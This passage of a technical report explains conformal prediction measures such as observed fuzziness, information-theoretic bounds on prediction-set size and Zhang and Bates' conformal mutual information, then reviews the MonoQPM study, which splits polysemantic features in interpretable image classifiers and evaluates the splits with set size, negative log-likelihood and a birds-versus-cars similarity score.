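where $|C(x_i)|$ is the number of labels in the set. The researcher has to choose a coverage level first, and a comparison that favours one classifier at 80% could favour another at 95%. Observed fuzziness avoids this choice. It uses the conformal p-value of each label, which is the share of scores at least as high as the label's own:

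$$p(x,y)=\frac{1+\#\{i : s_i\ge s(x,y)\}}{n+1}$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the label's own score. A low p-value means the label fits the input worse than almost all the true labels fit their calibration inputs. In the bird example, three of the nine calibration scores are at or above the Western Gull's 0.55, so its p-value is 4/10. The other labels have p-values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At any coverage level, the prediction set contains exactly the labels whose p-value exceeds *α*.

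Observed fuzziness adds up the p-values of the false labels and averages the result over the test examples:

$$\mathrm{OF}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \sum_{y\neq y_i}p(x_i,y)$$

If the bird is a Western Gull, the fuzziness for this photograph is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) introduced the measure in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*. They break ties at random, which would give an expected value of 0.45 here. The gap shrinks as the calibration set grows, but researchers should still compare only values calculated in the same way.

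Vovk and colleagues show that the sum of all the p-values equals the set size averaged over every value of *α* from 0 to 1. For the new photograph, the set has four labels when *α* is below 0.1, three from 0.1 to 0.2, two from 0.2 to 0.3, one from 0.3 to 0.4 and none above that, so the average is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0. Observed fuzziness is therefore the number of false labels in the set, averaged over all coverage levels. It gives 10% coverage as much weight as 90%, although few people would use a classifier at 10%.

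A similar measure, plain "fuzziness", leaves out the largest p-value instead of the true label's. If the bird were a California Gull, the plain version would still be 0.6 but the observed version would be 0.7. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions* (2022) uses the plain version because average set size is a coarse measure and small changes in an algorithm can produce substantially different sets.

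Vovk and colleagues give a reason to prefer average set size and observed fuzziness to most of the alternatives. They asked which score would do best if the researcher knew the true probability of every label, and found that no score beats the true probabilities on either measure. This isn't so for plain fuzziness or for another popular measure, the share of sets with more than one label.

Suppose there are three labels with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At 80% coverage, a score based on the true probabilities always gives the two most likely labels. A cruder score that treats the two less likely labels as equal gives the top label alone 40% of the time and all three labels 60% of the time. The cruder score produces fewer sets with more than one label (60% rather than 100%), but its average set size is larger (2.2 rather than 2). Counting the sets with more than one label would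 therefore favor the cruder score, even though it ignores a real difference between two labels.

### An upper limit on the remaining uncertainty

If a prediction set always contained the true label, and its labels were all equally likely, the remaining uncertainty would be the logarithm of the set's size. Natural logarithms give this in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Real sets sometimes miss the true label, and some of their labels are likelier than others, so size is a less direct measure of uncertainty. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) used the relationship between size and uncertainty only as "an explanatory lens" when comparing ways of scoring a language model's answers, not as proof that their own scores must do better.

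Correia and colleagues derived a precise relationship from communication theory. In what engineers call list decoding, a receiver gets a garbled message and returns a list of what the sender may have meant. The receiver makes an error if the true message isn't on the list. A conformal set is a list of this kind, with the label as the message and the photograph as its garbled version. Fano's inequality, a classical result, relates the error rate to the remaining uncertainty, and *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) gives a version for lists with a fixed maximum length. Correia and colleagues adapted it to conformal sets. For *K* classes and *α* below 0.5,

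$$H(Y\mid X)\ \le\ h(\alpha)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(K-|C|)\ \big|\ \text{miss}\big]+(1-\alpha_n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln|C|\ \big|\ \text{hit}\big]$$

The left side is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label once we know the input. On the right, $h(\alpha)=-\alpha\ln\alpha-(1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)$ is the uncertainty about whether the set contains the true label. The middle term covers the case where the true label could be any label outside the set, and the last term covers the case where it could be any label inside. $\alpha_n$ is $\alpha-1/(n+1)$, which is almost the same as $\alpha$ for a large calibration set. The right side is an upper limit because it treats all labels inside the set as equally likely, and does the same for those outside, which gives the most uncertainty.

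With 200 classes, 90% coverage and five labels in every set, the three terms are about 0.33, 0.53 and 1.45, so at most 2.30 nats of uncertainty remain, compared with 5.30 without any information about the bird. If the sets shrink to three labels, the limit falls to 1.84 nats. With a single label in every set, it would be 0.85 nats, because the formula still allows for 10% of sets to miss the true label, which could then be any of the others. The limit would be 0.85 nats even for a classifier that identified every bird with certainty.

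$H(Y\mid X)$ depends only on the photographs and their labels, so it is the same for every classifier, though a better classifier gives a tighter bound on it. To judge a representation, we need the uncertainty about the label that remains when we know only the features. Correia and colleagues give a version of the bound for the model's output, and the same reasoning works for features, as long as the prediction sets depend only on those features.

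Correia and colleagues also found that the sets shrank when the researchers added information about the label. CIFAR-100's classes belong to 20 broader groups. At 99% coverage, an ordinary classifier's THR sets had 19.7 labels on average. The average fell to 18.1 when they supplied the correct group for 10% of the images, to 15.7 for 30%, and to 10.3 for all of them. Accuracy rose from 72% to 79%.

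The inequality alone doesn't show that smaller sets mean more information. It gives an upper limit on uncertainty, which can fall while the uncertainty itself stays the same. Correia and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how close their limits are to the true value.

### A loss for labels and misses

Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, obtained limits on both sides by changing the definition of uncertainty. They start from a loss that charges for every label in a set Γ and for missing the true one:

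$$\ell_\lambda(Y,\Gamma)=|\Gamma|+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{1}(Y\notin\Gamma)$$

Each label in the set adds a penalty of 1, and a miss adds a penalty of 1/*λ*, where *λ* is between 0 and 1. Including a label with probability *p* adds 1 and reduces the expected penalty for a miss by *p*/*λ*, so the label is worth including if *p* is at least *λ*. The best set therefore contains every label with probability at least *λ*, which is exactly a THR set. In the bird example the cut-off was 0.30, which corresponds to a penalty of 3.33 for a miss.

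The conformal entropy $H_\lambda(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that anyone could achieve by choosing sets with knowledge of *X*. Each label contributes either 1, if it belongs in the set, or its share of the charge for misses:

$$H_\lambda(Y\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y \min\Big(1,\ \frac{p(y\mid X)}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]$$

If the classifier's four probabilities are correct, the new photograph contributes 1 for each gull, 0.12/0.30 = 0.40 for the tern and 0.08/0.30 = 0.27 for the Mallard, for a total of 2.67. Like ordinary entropy, this total is high when many labels remain plausible.

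Information is then a reduction in entropy. Suppose that a researcher already has some features *Z* and adds others, *X*. The conformal mutual information is the amount by which the new features lower the best achievable loss:

$$I_\lambda=H_\lambda(Y\mid Z)-H_\lambda(Y\mid Z,X)$$

It is never negative, since anyone who has *X* can ignore it.

### Recovering Shannon information

Zhang and Bates proved that averaging this quantity over all values of *λ* gives ordinary (Shannon) mutual information, which Parisini and colleagues used to measure leakage:

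$$I_{\text{Shannon}}=\int_0^1 I_\lambda\,d\lambda$$

In a small example of the integral, four species, two of them gulls, are equally likely, and a new feature reveals whether the bird is a gull. Either way, two equally likely species remain. Without the feature, each species has a probability of 0.25. For *λ* up to 0.25, the best set contains all four species and the loss is 4. Above that, the best set is empty and the loss is 1/*λ*. With the feature, the loss is 2 for *λ* up to 0.5 and 1/*λ* above that.

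The feature therefore saves 2 when *λ* is at most 0.25, 1/*λ* − 2 when *λ* is between 0.25 and 0.5, and nothing when *λ* is higher. The area under this curve is 0.5 + (ln 2 − 0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. This equals the Shannon information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Shannon information gives every value of *λ* the same weight, while set size at one coverage level depends on values near a particular cut-off. Two features with equal Shannon information can therefore differ in how much they shrink the sets. Zhang and Bates built two features with nearly identical Shannon information for an artificial task with 24 classes. One helped to distinguish eight rare classes, and the other helped to distinguish four common ones. The rare-class feature shrank the sets more at coverage levels above 60%, and the common-class feature shrank them more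 at low coverage. High coverage requires the sets to include the true label even when it is a rare class, so information about rare classes is more useful there.

### Limits on the reduction in set size

The central theorem concerns the quantity that researchers actually measure. Let Δ be the average set size with the old features minus the average with the old and new features together. Write $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for the probability cut-offs that calibration produces in the two cases, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ for the actual rates of misses. For THR,

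$$I_{\lambda_2}-D_2+\frac{\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1}{\lambda_2}\ \le\ \Delta\ \le\ I_{\lambda_1}+D_1+\frac{\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1}{\lambda_1}$$

The *I* terms are the conformal mutual information of the new features at the two cut-offs. If the other terms were zero, the reduction in set size would lie between these two amounts of information.

The *D* terms measure model error, the extra loss from relying on a classifier's probabilities when they are wrong. In the bird example, suppose the true probability of California Gull is 0.15 instead of 0.35, and Western Gull has the other 0.20. Including California Gull adds 1 to the loss and removes only 0.15/0.30 = 0.50, so the error adds 0.50 to the loss on this photograph.

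The remaining terms correct for differences in miss rate. Both classifiers are calibrated to the same target coverage, but with a finite calibration set one may miss slightly more often than the other, and this alone may make its sets smaller. If the cut-off is 0.05, a difference of one percentage point in miss rate corresponds to a correction of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 labels. Averaged over calibration sets, the correction shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ under a mild condition on the cut-offs.

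The limits on the reduction in set size can be far apart, even when the probabilities are perfect and the sets always contain the true label. In the four-species example, the cut-off is 0.25 without the feature and 0.5 with it, and the sets shrink from four labels to two. The upper limit is the information at 0.25, which is 2, the same as the actual reduction. The lower limit is the information at 0.5, which is 0.

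Zhang and Bates checked the limits on artificial data with known probabilities and on eight real datasets. In small samples the measured reductions sometimes fell outside the limits, but the average distance approached zero as the samples grew. On one dataset, of wine ratings, the THR reductions fell slightly outside the limits in roughly 60 to 80% of the random draws. The true probabilities are unknown for real data, so the researchers had to set the *D* terms to zero, and they regard these results as corroboration, not a strict test. At 99% coverage the limits became much wider for most datasets and the violations larger, because the cut-offs are very low and small differences in misses have a large effect.

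The theorem for APS is weaker. An APS set has a different probability cut-off for each input, so the correction depends on how the miss rate varies between inputs. A larger calibration set generally doesn't remove that variation.

### Why damaged features shouldn't look better

A good measure of information should not rise when someone damages the data, just as blurring a photograph can't add information about the species in it. Shannon information meets this requirement exactly, because the data processing inequality guarantees that a blurred or noisy version $\tilde X$ of *X* can't contain more information about the label than *X* does.

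Zhang and Bates proved an approximate version for set size. If $\tilde\Delta$ is the reduction from adding the damaged features and $\tilde\varepsilon_2$ is the rate of misses with them, then

$$\tilde\Delta\ \le\ \Delta+D_2+\frac{\tilde\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_2}{\lambda_2}$$

The damaged features can appear better only if the classifier with the intact features makes errors or if the miss rates differ. Experiments tested this by blurring images and adding noise to tables of measurements. On average, the intact features usually gave the larger reduction, although the damaged ones sometimes seemed more informative when the calibration set was very small.

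Model error matters most when researchers compare representations. A classifier that uses the intact features poorly has a large $D_2$, and its sets may be larger than those of a well-trained classifier with blurred features. A difference in set size depends on both how informative the features are about the label and how well each classifier uses them, so researchers can attribute the difference to the features only if they train both classifiers equally well.

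### Choosing features by set size

To see whether set size and Shannon information differ in practice, Zhang and Bates used each of them to choose features. They trained one classifier per dataset that could make predictions from any subset of the features (for the artificial data, they calculated the true probabilities instead). At each step they added the feature that most improved the chosen criterion, until none were left. They used half of the held-out data to decide the order, a quarter to calibrate and a quarter to test. The results below are average THR set sizes at 90% coverage over all the steps and ten random splits of the data:

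| Dataset | Classes | Set-size reduction (THR) | Shannon information | Gain in accuracy | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 40 | 2.24 | 2.45 | 3.61 | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 12.68 | 13.76 | 12.87 | 14.24 |
| Printed letters | 26 | 2.75 | 2.80 | 2.88 | 4.46 |
| Forest types | 7 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| Human activities | 6 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Choosing by set size usually gave the smallest sets, which is partly expected because the method selects for the outcome shown in the table. Shannon information often led to a different order, which is more informative. On CIFAR-100, choosing by Shannon information gave sets with about one more label on average, and the gap remained when the researchers trained a separate classifier for each subset.

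On the artificial data, choosing by accuracy gave the most accurate classifier, at 76.8% compared with 75.0% when choosing by set size, but it also gave the largest sets, larger even than those from a random order. Zhang and Bates designed these data so that the criteria would disagree. Eight common classes made up 70% of the examples, and 32 rare classes the rest. The criteria probably disagreed because features for the common classes raise accuracy quickly, while 90% coverage also requires covering most of the rare examples.

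The last two rows show that set size does little to distinguish good features from very good ones when the task is easy and has few classes. The sets must contain the true label 90% of the time, so their average size can't be below 0.9. On the human activity data, every criterion came within about 0.1 of that minimum, and even a random order reached 1.00.

The experiment also doesn't show that choosing features by set size gives better features in general. On CIFAR-100, choosing by set size gave a top-5 accuracy (how often the true label is among the five most likely) of 75.3%, which was higher than the 74.1% from choosing by Shannon information but practically the same as the 75.2% from choosing by accuracy.

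### Information that nobody can read

The candidate features for CIFAR-100 were 64 groups of four channels from the last convolutional layer of a trained network, with the channels grouped in their existing order. Zhang and Bates didn't ask what any group represented. Their theory didn't require it, because features matter there only through the probabilities of the labels given those features.

A representation can therefore become unreadable without losing any information. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features, one for white plumage and one for webbed feet. A researcher replaces the first with a feature that is active when exactly one of the two properties is present, which is not a concept people use. The new feature and the webbed-feet feature together still determine whether the plumage is white, so the probability of every species stays the same, and so does the conformal entropy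 at every *λ*.

With a sufficiently flexible classifier, the sets would stay the same size too. A classifier that only adds up its features, as a QPM does, might do worse with the new pair because it can't easily undo the recoding, and this model error could make its sets larger. For such a classifier, set size also depends on whether the information is in a form that a sum can use, which may not be a form that people can understand.

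Under this theory, a redundant concept adds no value, even if it is easy to understand. If the other features already determine whether a bird has webbed feet, adding a perfect "webbed feet" feature provides no new information about the species, and the sets should not shrink. Leakage, however, can add information about the label. The leaky digit scores in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment predicted the class label better than the true concept labels could, so they are better than correct scores by the standard of label information.

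If a feature is split into two parts and its original activation can be computed from them, the data processing inequality implies that the original feature can't contain more information about the label than the two parts together. Splitting should therefore leave the prediction sets the same size or make them smaller, apart from model error and calibration noise. Smaller sets are evidence that the split separated inputs with different labels, but a split along a pattern nobody could describe would produce the same evidence.

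## Using set size to test whether split features are better concepts

Norrenbrock and colleagues tested whether splitting polysemantic features yields better concepts. They took trained image classifiers, divided each feature into what appeared to be separate concepts, and checked whether the conformal prediction sets got smaller. They didn't retrain the networks, so only how the features contributed to the class scores changed.

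Earlier methods such as *PURE* (2024) split a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons that each respond to something more specific. But Norrenbrock and colleagues point out that in such work the network either doesn't use the split neurons or combines them in a way nobody can follow. They wanted a classifier in which people could trace how the quality of a split affects the predictions.

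### The class table

They chose the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM), which Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) introduced in *QPM*. The researchers first train an ordinary "dense" network, in which all 2,048 final features contribute to every class. A penalty during this training encourages the features to respond to different parts of the image. An optimisation program then picks 50 features and gives five to each class. It favours features that correlate with the class and differ from one another, and no two classes may have the same five. Finally, they train the network further with these assignments fixed, so that the features adapt to their classes. *DINO-QPM* (2026) extends the method to large pretrained vision models.

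Each feature is either assigned to a class or not, and a class's score is the sum of its five features' activations. In one QPM, the Shiny Cowbird and the Bronzed Cowbird share four features, and the model tells them apart by a fifth that responds to the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye. This simplicity reduces accuracy only slightly. The QPM was 85.1% accurate on the bird dataset CUB, compared with 86.6% for the dense network, and 74.2% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 76.1%.

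Superposition needs a more flexible final step than QPM has. In the pentagon network from the start of this report, recovering one of the five features means weighting the two dimensions differently, sometimes with a negative weight. A QPM class can only add up five features at full strength, so it can't subtract one feature to cancel its overlap with another. Norrenbrock and colleagues conclude that the table rules out superposition in the final features, although *QPM* had said only that the table "likely prohibits" it. Earlier layers may still use superposition. Fifty features can describe 200 species without superposition, because the species reuse the same parts in different combinations. The AI company Anthropic calls this "composition" and treats it as separate from superposition.

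The table doesn't prevent a feature from responding to several concepts. With 200 species, five features per species and 50 features in total, the average feature is assigned to 20 species. Training rewards it for firing on all 20, whether or not they have anything in common. If the 20 are gulls and sparrows, the feature may most easily learn to detect two things, one for each group. A gull photograph then also raises the scores of the sparrow classes, but this hardly affects the training loss as long as those scores stay far below the correct class's score.

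In an appendix to *QPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that features may therefore be monosemantic among similar classes and polysemantic overall. Their evidence comes from the red-eye feature. For the two cowbirds alone, its activation was higher by almost four times its average when annotators had marked a red eye. Across all species, it was much less sensitive to red eyes because it also responded to other things on other birds. They call this evidence anecdotal because it concerns a single feature.

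### How a mixed feature enlarges the sets

Take again the feature that responds to white plumage and to headlamps. On a photograph of a gull, it rightly raises the scores of the gull and tern classes, but it also raises those of a sedan and a coupe. Splitting the feature takes about 1.2 off the sedan's score. It takes about 1.7 off the coupe's, because the coupe has a second feature with the same problem. Turning the class scores into probabilities gives these results:

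| Label | Probability before | APS score before | Probability after | APS score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Tern | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Sedan | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Coupe | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Sparrow | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the set contains the gull, the tern and the sedan before the split, and only the gull and the tern afterwards.

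This comparison isn't fair yet, because the threshold of 0.90 came from the unsplit model, and splitting changes the scores on the calibration photographs. The gull's APS score rose from 0.60 to 0.70. If the true labels of many calibration photographs also score higher, the threshold will rise. At a threshold of 0.94, the set would include the sparrow and have three labels again. So we have to recompute the threshold after the split and compare the two models at the same coverage.

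Norrenbrock and colleagues expect most interference to fall on classes that the model already considers unlikely, because training would have removed false activation on close competitors. APS is more sensitive to these unlikely classes than THR. Suppose that the plausible birds have a total probability of 0.80 and 100 car classes share the rest, roughly 0.002 each. A THR cut-off of 0.05 would exclude every car, but an APS set with a threshold of 0.90 would need about 50 cars to bring the total from 0.80 to 0.90. The study's main measure is therefore observed fuzziness with APS scores, the number of false labels in the set averaged over all coverage levels.

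### Finding the concepts in a feature

Norrenbrock and colleagues call the split version of a QPM a MonoQPM. To build one, they start by collecting, for each feature, the training photographs that belong to its classes and that the QPM classifies correctly. Then they look at how the network computed that feature for those photographs.

Most of the networks in the study use ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. For each channel (one map of activations across the image) in each layer up to a certain depth, the procedure records the share of positions with positive values. This gives each photograph a long list of numbers describing which parts of the network were on, but not how strongly. The approach comes from spline theory, which describes how a network divides its inputs into regions. The researchers hypothesized that different concepts behind one feature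 would lie in different regions.

The depth matters because the last layers mostly reflect which class the network is about to choose. To decide where to stop, the procedure calculates how many dimensions the lists effectively use in each layer:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

Each $\sigma_i$ measures the spread of the photographs along one direction. If the photographs spread equally along two directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is 2. The procedure stops at the last peak of this ratio before its overall maximum. Including the final 30% of the network produced more concepts per feature but worse prediction sets.

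Next, the procedure compresses the lists to a single number per photograph. Principal component analysis first keeps the directions with the most spread. Linear discriminant analysis then uses the class labels to find the one direction that best separates photographs of different classes, relative to the variation within each class. MonoQPM needs no labels for concepts, but because it looks for groups along a direction chosen to separate classes, it's more likely to find divisions that help with classification than ones that cut across the classes.

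The photographs now lie along a line, where two concepts should appear as two clumps. A Gaussian mixture model fits a number of bell curves, *m*, to the line. More curves always fit at least as well, so the procedure chooses the *m* with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra ones:

$$\mathrm{BIC}(m)=(3m-1)\ln n-2\ln \hat L(m)$$

Here *n* is the number of photographs and $\hat L(m)$ is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. A typical CUB feature has about 600 training photographs. Adding a second curve adds three parameters and increases the penalty by 3 ln 600, or about 19, so the log-likelihood has to rise by at least 9.6 to justify the second curve. Statisticians usually regard a BIC difference of 10 as very strong evidence, and the differences for the features that MonoQPM split were typically ten times as large. Differences of that size are good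 evidence against a single bell curve but weaker evidence for two concepts, since two curves can also fit a single lopsided clump better than one curve can.

Finally, the procedure assigns each new concept to the classes whose photographs belong to its clump with an average probability of at least $1/(2m)$. For example, one CUB feature split into a concept for white seabirds and another for sparrows. The Glaucous-winged Gull got only the seabird concept. The Parakeet Auklet, a small dark seabird with a pale belly, got both because its average probabilities, 0.66 and 0.34, exceed the threshold of 0.25.

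### Choosing the active concept

When the feature fires on a new photograph, MonoQPM has to decide which of its concepts is present. It could repeat the analysis of internal activations, but it uses a simpler rule based on the QPM's own class scores. Among the classes that have the feature, it finds the one with the highest score. That class's concepts count as present, and the others as absent:

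$$f_c=\begin{cases} f_d & \text{if the highest-scoring class of feature } d \text{ has concept } c\\ \mu_d & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The constant $\mu_d$ is the feature's resting value, which it takes when it detects nothing. Each class then sums its five features as before, using the strongest of its own concepts for each feature. In the gull photograph, the gull has the highest score, so "white plumage" keeps the full activation and "headlamps" drops to the resting value.

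The class with the highest score overall always keeps that score, and the other classes normally either keep theirs or lose points. MonoQPM therefore has the same accuracy as the QPM it came from. The rule also increases the model's confidence in its first choice, even when that choice is wrong. If the photograph shows a sedan that the QPM mistook for a gull, the split takes points away from the sedan class.

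To detect this kind of damage, Norrenbrock and colleagues also report the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the true label. In the example, the split lowers this loss by 0.15 if the photograph shows a gull, from 0.51 to 0.36, but raises it by 1.01 if it shows a sedan, from 2.21 to 3.22. One such sedan photograph therefore cancels the benefit from almost seven gull photographs. Norrenbrock and colleagues count a split as good if it reduces APS fuzziness without increasing the negative log-likelihood, and as excellent if it also reduces THR fuzziness.

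The rule also limits the possible explanations for smaller sets. MonoQPM computes its new class scores from the QPM's features and a fixed table, so the scores can't contain any information about the label that the features lacked. Apart from calibration noise, the sets can therefore shrink only if model error, as Zhang and Bates define it, falls. Smaller sets would mean that the QPM had been adding up its features badly, as the interference account predicts.

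### Results on four datasets

Norrenbrock and colleagues compared MonoQPM with the unsplit QPM, the original dense network, and a simpler baseline for splitting features. The baseline groups a feature's classes by how similar their weights were in the dense network, ignoring the internal activations. It puts each class in exactly one group, and the researchers choose the number of groups. The conformal set-up follows *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025).

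These fuzziness values for ResNet-50 are averages over several training runs, and lower is better. Stanford Cars contains photographs of 196 types of car, and CUBCars combines it with CUB.

| Dataset and score | QPM | Baseline, 2 concepts per feature | Baseline, 3 concepts per feature | MonoQPM | Dense network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, APS | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 2.05 |
| Stanford Cars, APS | 1.92 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
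| CUBCars, APS | 3.82 | 2.71 | 2.68 | 2.69 | 3.05 |
| ImageNet, APS | 20.46 | 17.03 | 17.00 | 16.45 | 5.49 |
| CUB, THR | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.03 | 0.65 |
| Stanford Cars, THR | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| CUBCars, THR | 1.31 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, THR | 9.73 | 10.20 | 11.28 | 9.33 | 2.15 |

MonoQPM lowered APS fuzziness by 20 to 30% on every dataset. THR fuzziness fell by only 4 to 13%, as we would expect if the split mostly affects unlikely classes. On ImageNet, MonoQPM's APS sets were only 66% as large as the QPM's at 88% coverage, but averaged over all coverage levels, fuzziness fell to 80% of its original value.

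The negative log-likelihood barely changed. It stayed at 0.69 on CUB and 0.40 on Stanford Cars, fell from 0.55 to 0.54 on CUBCars, and rose from 1.35 to 1.36 on ImageNet. So overconfidence at the expense of the true labels does not explain why the sets shrank. The share of CUB photographs whose true label was among the model's ten most likely rose by 0.16 percentage points.

The baseline's APS was almost level with MonoQPM's on CUB and CUBCars and clearly better on Stanford Cars, where three groups per feature reduced fuzziness to 1.32, compared with MonoQPM's 1.47. Grouping similar classes is therefore enough to get most of the improvement in APS, without analyzing what the feature responds to.

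MonoQPM's advantage over the baseline shows in the other measures. On CUB, the baseline raised the negative log-likelihood from 0.69 to 0.72 with two groups and to 0.78 with three. On ImageNet, it made THR fuzziness worse. Norrenbrock and colleagues also varied the number of features and the number per class on four datasets, including one of aircraft. MonoQPM improved THR fuzziness in 88 to 100% of the configurations, depending on the dataset. The two-group baseline improved it in 94% on CUBCars but only 6% on the aircraft dataset. Both methods improved APS fuzziness in every configuration, so that measure could not be used to distinguish MonoQPM's more careful split from the baseline's cruder one.

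The dense network's results show why different models shouldn't be compared by set size. On ImageNet its APS fuzziness was 5.49, about a third of MonoQPM's, and its THR fuzziness was lower on every dataset. If smaller sets meant better concepts, the dense network would have the best ones, even though people can't interpret its features. MonoQPM had lower APS fuzziness on the three smaller datasets, though only by 0.01 on Stanford Cars. These differences reflect both the quality of the features and how much each model can do with them. Comparing a QPM with its own split version avoids this problem because both use the same frozen network.

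### Ruling out a simple change in confidence

A classifier's prediction sets can change size just because its probabilities become more or less extreme. Dividing all the class scores by a constant, called the temperature, has this effect without changing the order of the labels. A temperature below 1 makes the top label more probable and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

Norrenbrock and colleagues applied a range of temperatures to the unsplit QPM on CUB. Temperatures that improved THR fuzziness made APS fuzziness worse, and vice versa. MonoQPM improved both, so its effect wasn't equivalent to a change in temperature. This test is useful, but it only rules out rescaling all the scores by the same factor. MonoQPM's rule lowers the scores of some classes and leaves the favourite's score unchanged, so even a meaningless split combined with that rule would differ from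 a change in temperature.

In a second check, on CUBCars, the researchers used the baseline to split the features step by step and measured the fuzziness after each step. Both kinds of fuzziness fell at first, reached a minimum at about two concepts per feature, and then rose, so not every additional split helped. We would also expect a minimum at two if the main problem were features that respond to both birds and cars. But the baseline had grouped similar classes together, so we can't infer from this result what splits with no sensible basis would do.

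### Birds and cars

CUBCars provides something close to a known answer, because a correct split should put birds and cars in different concepts. QPMs trained on it often assigned the same feature to both bird and car classes.

To measure this, Norrenbrock and colleagues introduced Concept Classes Similarity. For each concept, they take every pair of classes that have it and average the pairs' similarity, then average the results over all the concepts:

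$$\mathrm{CCS}=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{|P_c|}\sum_{(u,v)\in P_c}\psi_{u,v}$$

$P_c$ is the set of pairs for concept *c*, and $n_c$ is the number of concepts. On CUBCars, the similarity $\psi_{u,v}$ is 1 if both classes are birds or both are cars, and 0 otherwise. A feature with three bird classes and two car classes has ten pairs, of which three are both birds and one is both cars, so it scores 0.40. If a split separates the birds from the cars, both new concepts score 1.

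The unsplit ResNet-50 QPM scored 0.62. MonoQPM scored 1.00, so none of its concepts mixed birds with cars. It also scored 1.00 on ResNet-34 and Inception-v3, where the unsplit QPMs scored 0.57 and 0.56. The baseline with two groups scored between 0.80 and 0.93.

This is the strongest evidence in the study that the splits follow real differences between concepts, because it doesn't depend on prediction sets. The procedure wasn't given information about which classes were birds, but it did have the class labels, and birds and cars look very different in photographs. A perfect score also doesn't mean that each learned concept matches a single real one. A "bird" concept that covered gulls, sparrows and owls would still score 1, and so would one that covered an arbitrary half of the gulls.

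CUBCars also shows that better separation doesn't always produce smaller sets. The two-group baseline left some birds and cars together, with a similarity of 0.93, but its THR fuzziness was 1.15, compared with 1.18 for MonoQPM, which separated them better. The researchers don't report the variation between training runs for these values, so the difference of 0.03 may be noise.

On ordinary data the evidence is less clear. For CUB, Norrenbrock and colleagues measured how similar two species are by comparing how often annotators had marked each of 312 attributes on them. The score rose from 0.64 for the QPM to 0.70 for MonoQPM, but the baseline also reached 0.70 with two groups, and 0.73 with three. A second version of the score used DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, to compare the parts of the photographs where the feature fired. MonoQPM again improved on the QPM, from 0.28 to 0.39,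 but the baseline did as well or better. Both scores favour the baseline because it groups similar classes by design. They also tend to rise as the groups get smaller, so they can't show when a feature has been split too far.

### How many concepts a feature contains

Quite different numbers of concepts per feature gave sets of nearly the same size, so set size is not a precise measure of whether a feature has been split correctly. Using the BIC, MonoQPM split each CUBCars feature into an average of 2.64 concepts. With other criteria, the average ranged from 2.03 to 3.74, but APS fuzziness stayed between 2.69 and 2.73 and THR fuzziness at 1.17 or 1.18.

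Changing the input to the clustering affected the number of concepts per feature even more. One variant used DINOv3's representation of the image region where the feature fired. On Stanford Cars, this gave 5.50 concepts per feature, compared with 2.38 for MonoQPM. Its APS fuzziness was lower (1.35 compared with 1.47) and its THR fuzziness slightly higher (0.71 compared with 0.69).

Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that all the successful methods split the same few features that cause most of the interference and disagree about the rest, which hardly matter for prediction. That is plausible, but it means set size can't show whether a given feature has two concepts or five. The number of concepts can also be misleading by itself. For one CUBCars feature, the BIC selected three concepts, but two of them had exactly the same classes, so for prediction the feature had split into only two.

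Looking at the photographs doesn't always help either. MonoQPM divided one CUB feature into white water birds and birds that resemble flycatchers. To a person, the feature might seem to be a single concept that responds to the eye in all of them, but the internal activations formed two clear clusters. Norrenbrock and colleagues trust the activations, arguing that people don't know which concepts the model relies on. The prediction sets can support that choice only indirectly, because the researchers measure fuzziness for the whole model and not for each split.

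### Networks where the gain is weaker

The results for ResNet-50 don't carry over fully to other networks. On Inception-v3, MonoQPM reduced APS fuzziness on CUB from 3.81 to 3.28, but the negative log-likelihood rose from 0.85 to 0.89. On Stanford Cars, THR fuzziness rose slightly, from 1.50 to 1.53. The results for ResNet-34 were more like those for ResNet-50, with lower APS and THR fuzziness on all three datasets tested.

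The weakest result came from Swin-tiny, a small transformer, tested on CUB. APS fuzziness fell 12%, from 1.56 to 1.38, but THR fuzziness rose from 1.33 to 1.36 and the negative log-likelihood rose from 0.81 to 0.87. By the researchers' own standard this isn't a good split, since it made the true labels less probable. They attribute this to Swin not using ReLU, which makes it less meaningful whether an activation is positive. Their explanation is less convincing because using the strength of the activations instead did no better, with a THR fuzziness of 1.42 and the same negative log-likelihood.

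Swin would look like a modest success if we saw only the APS results, which is a good reason to report APS fuzziness together with THR fuzziness and the negative log-likelihood.

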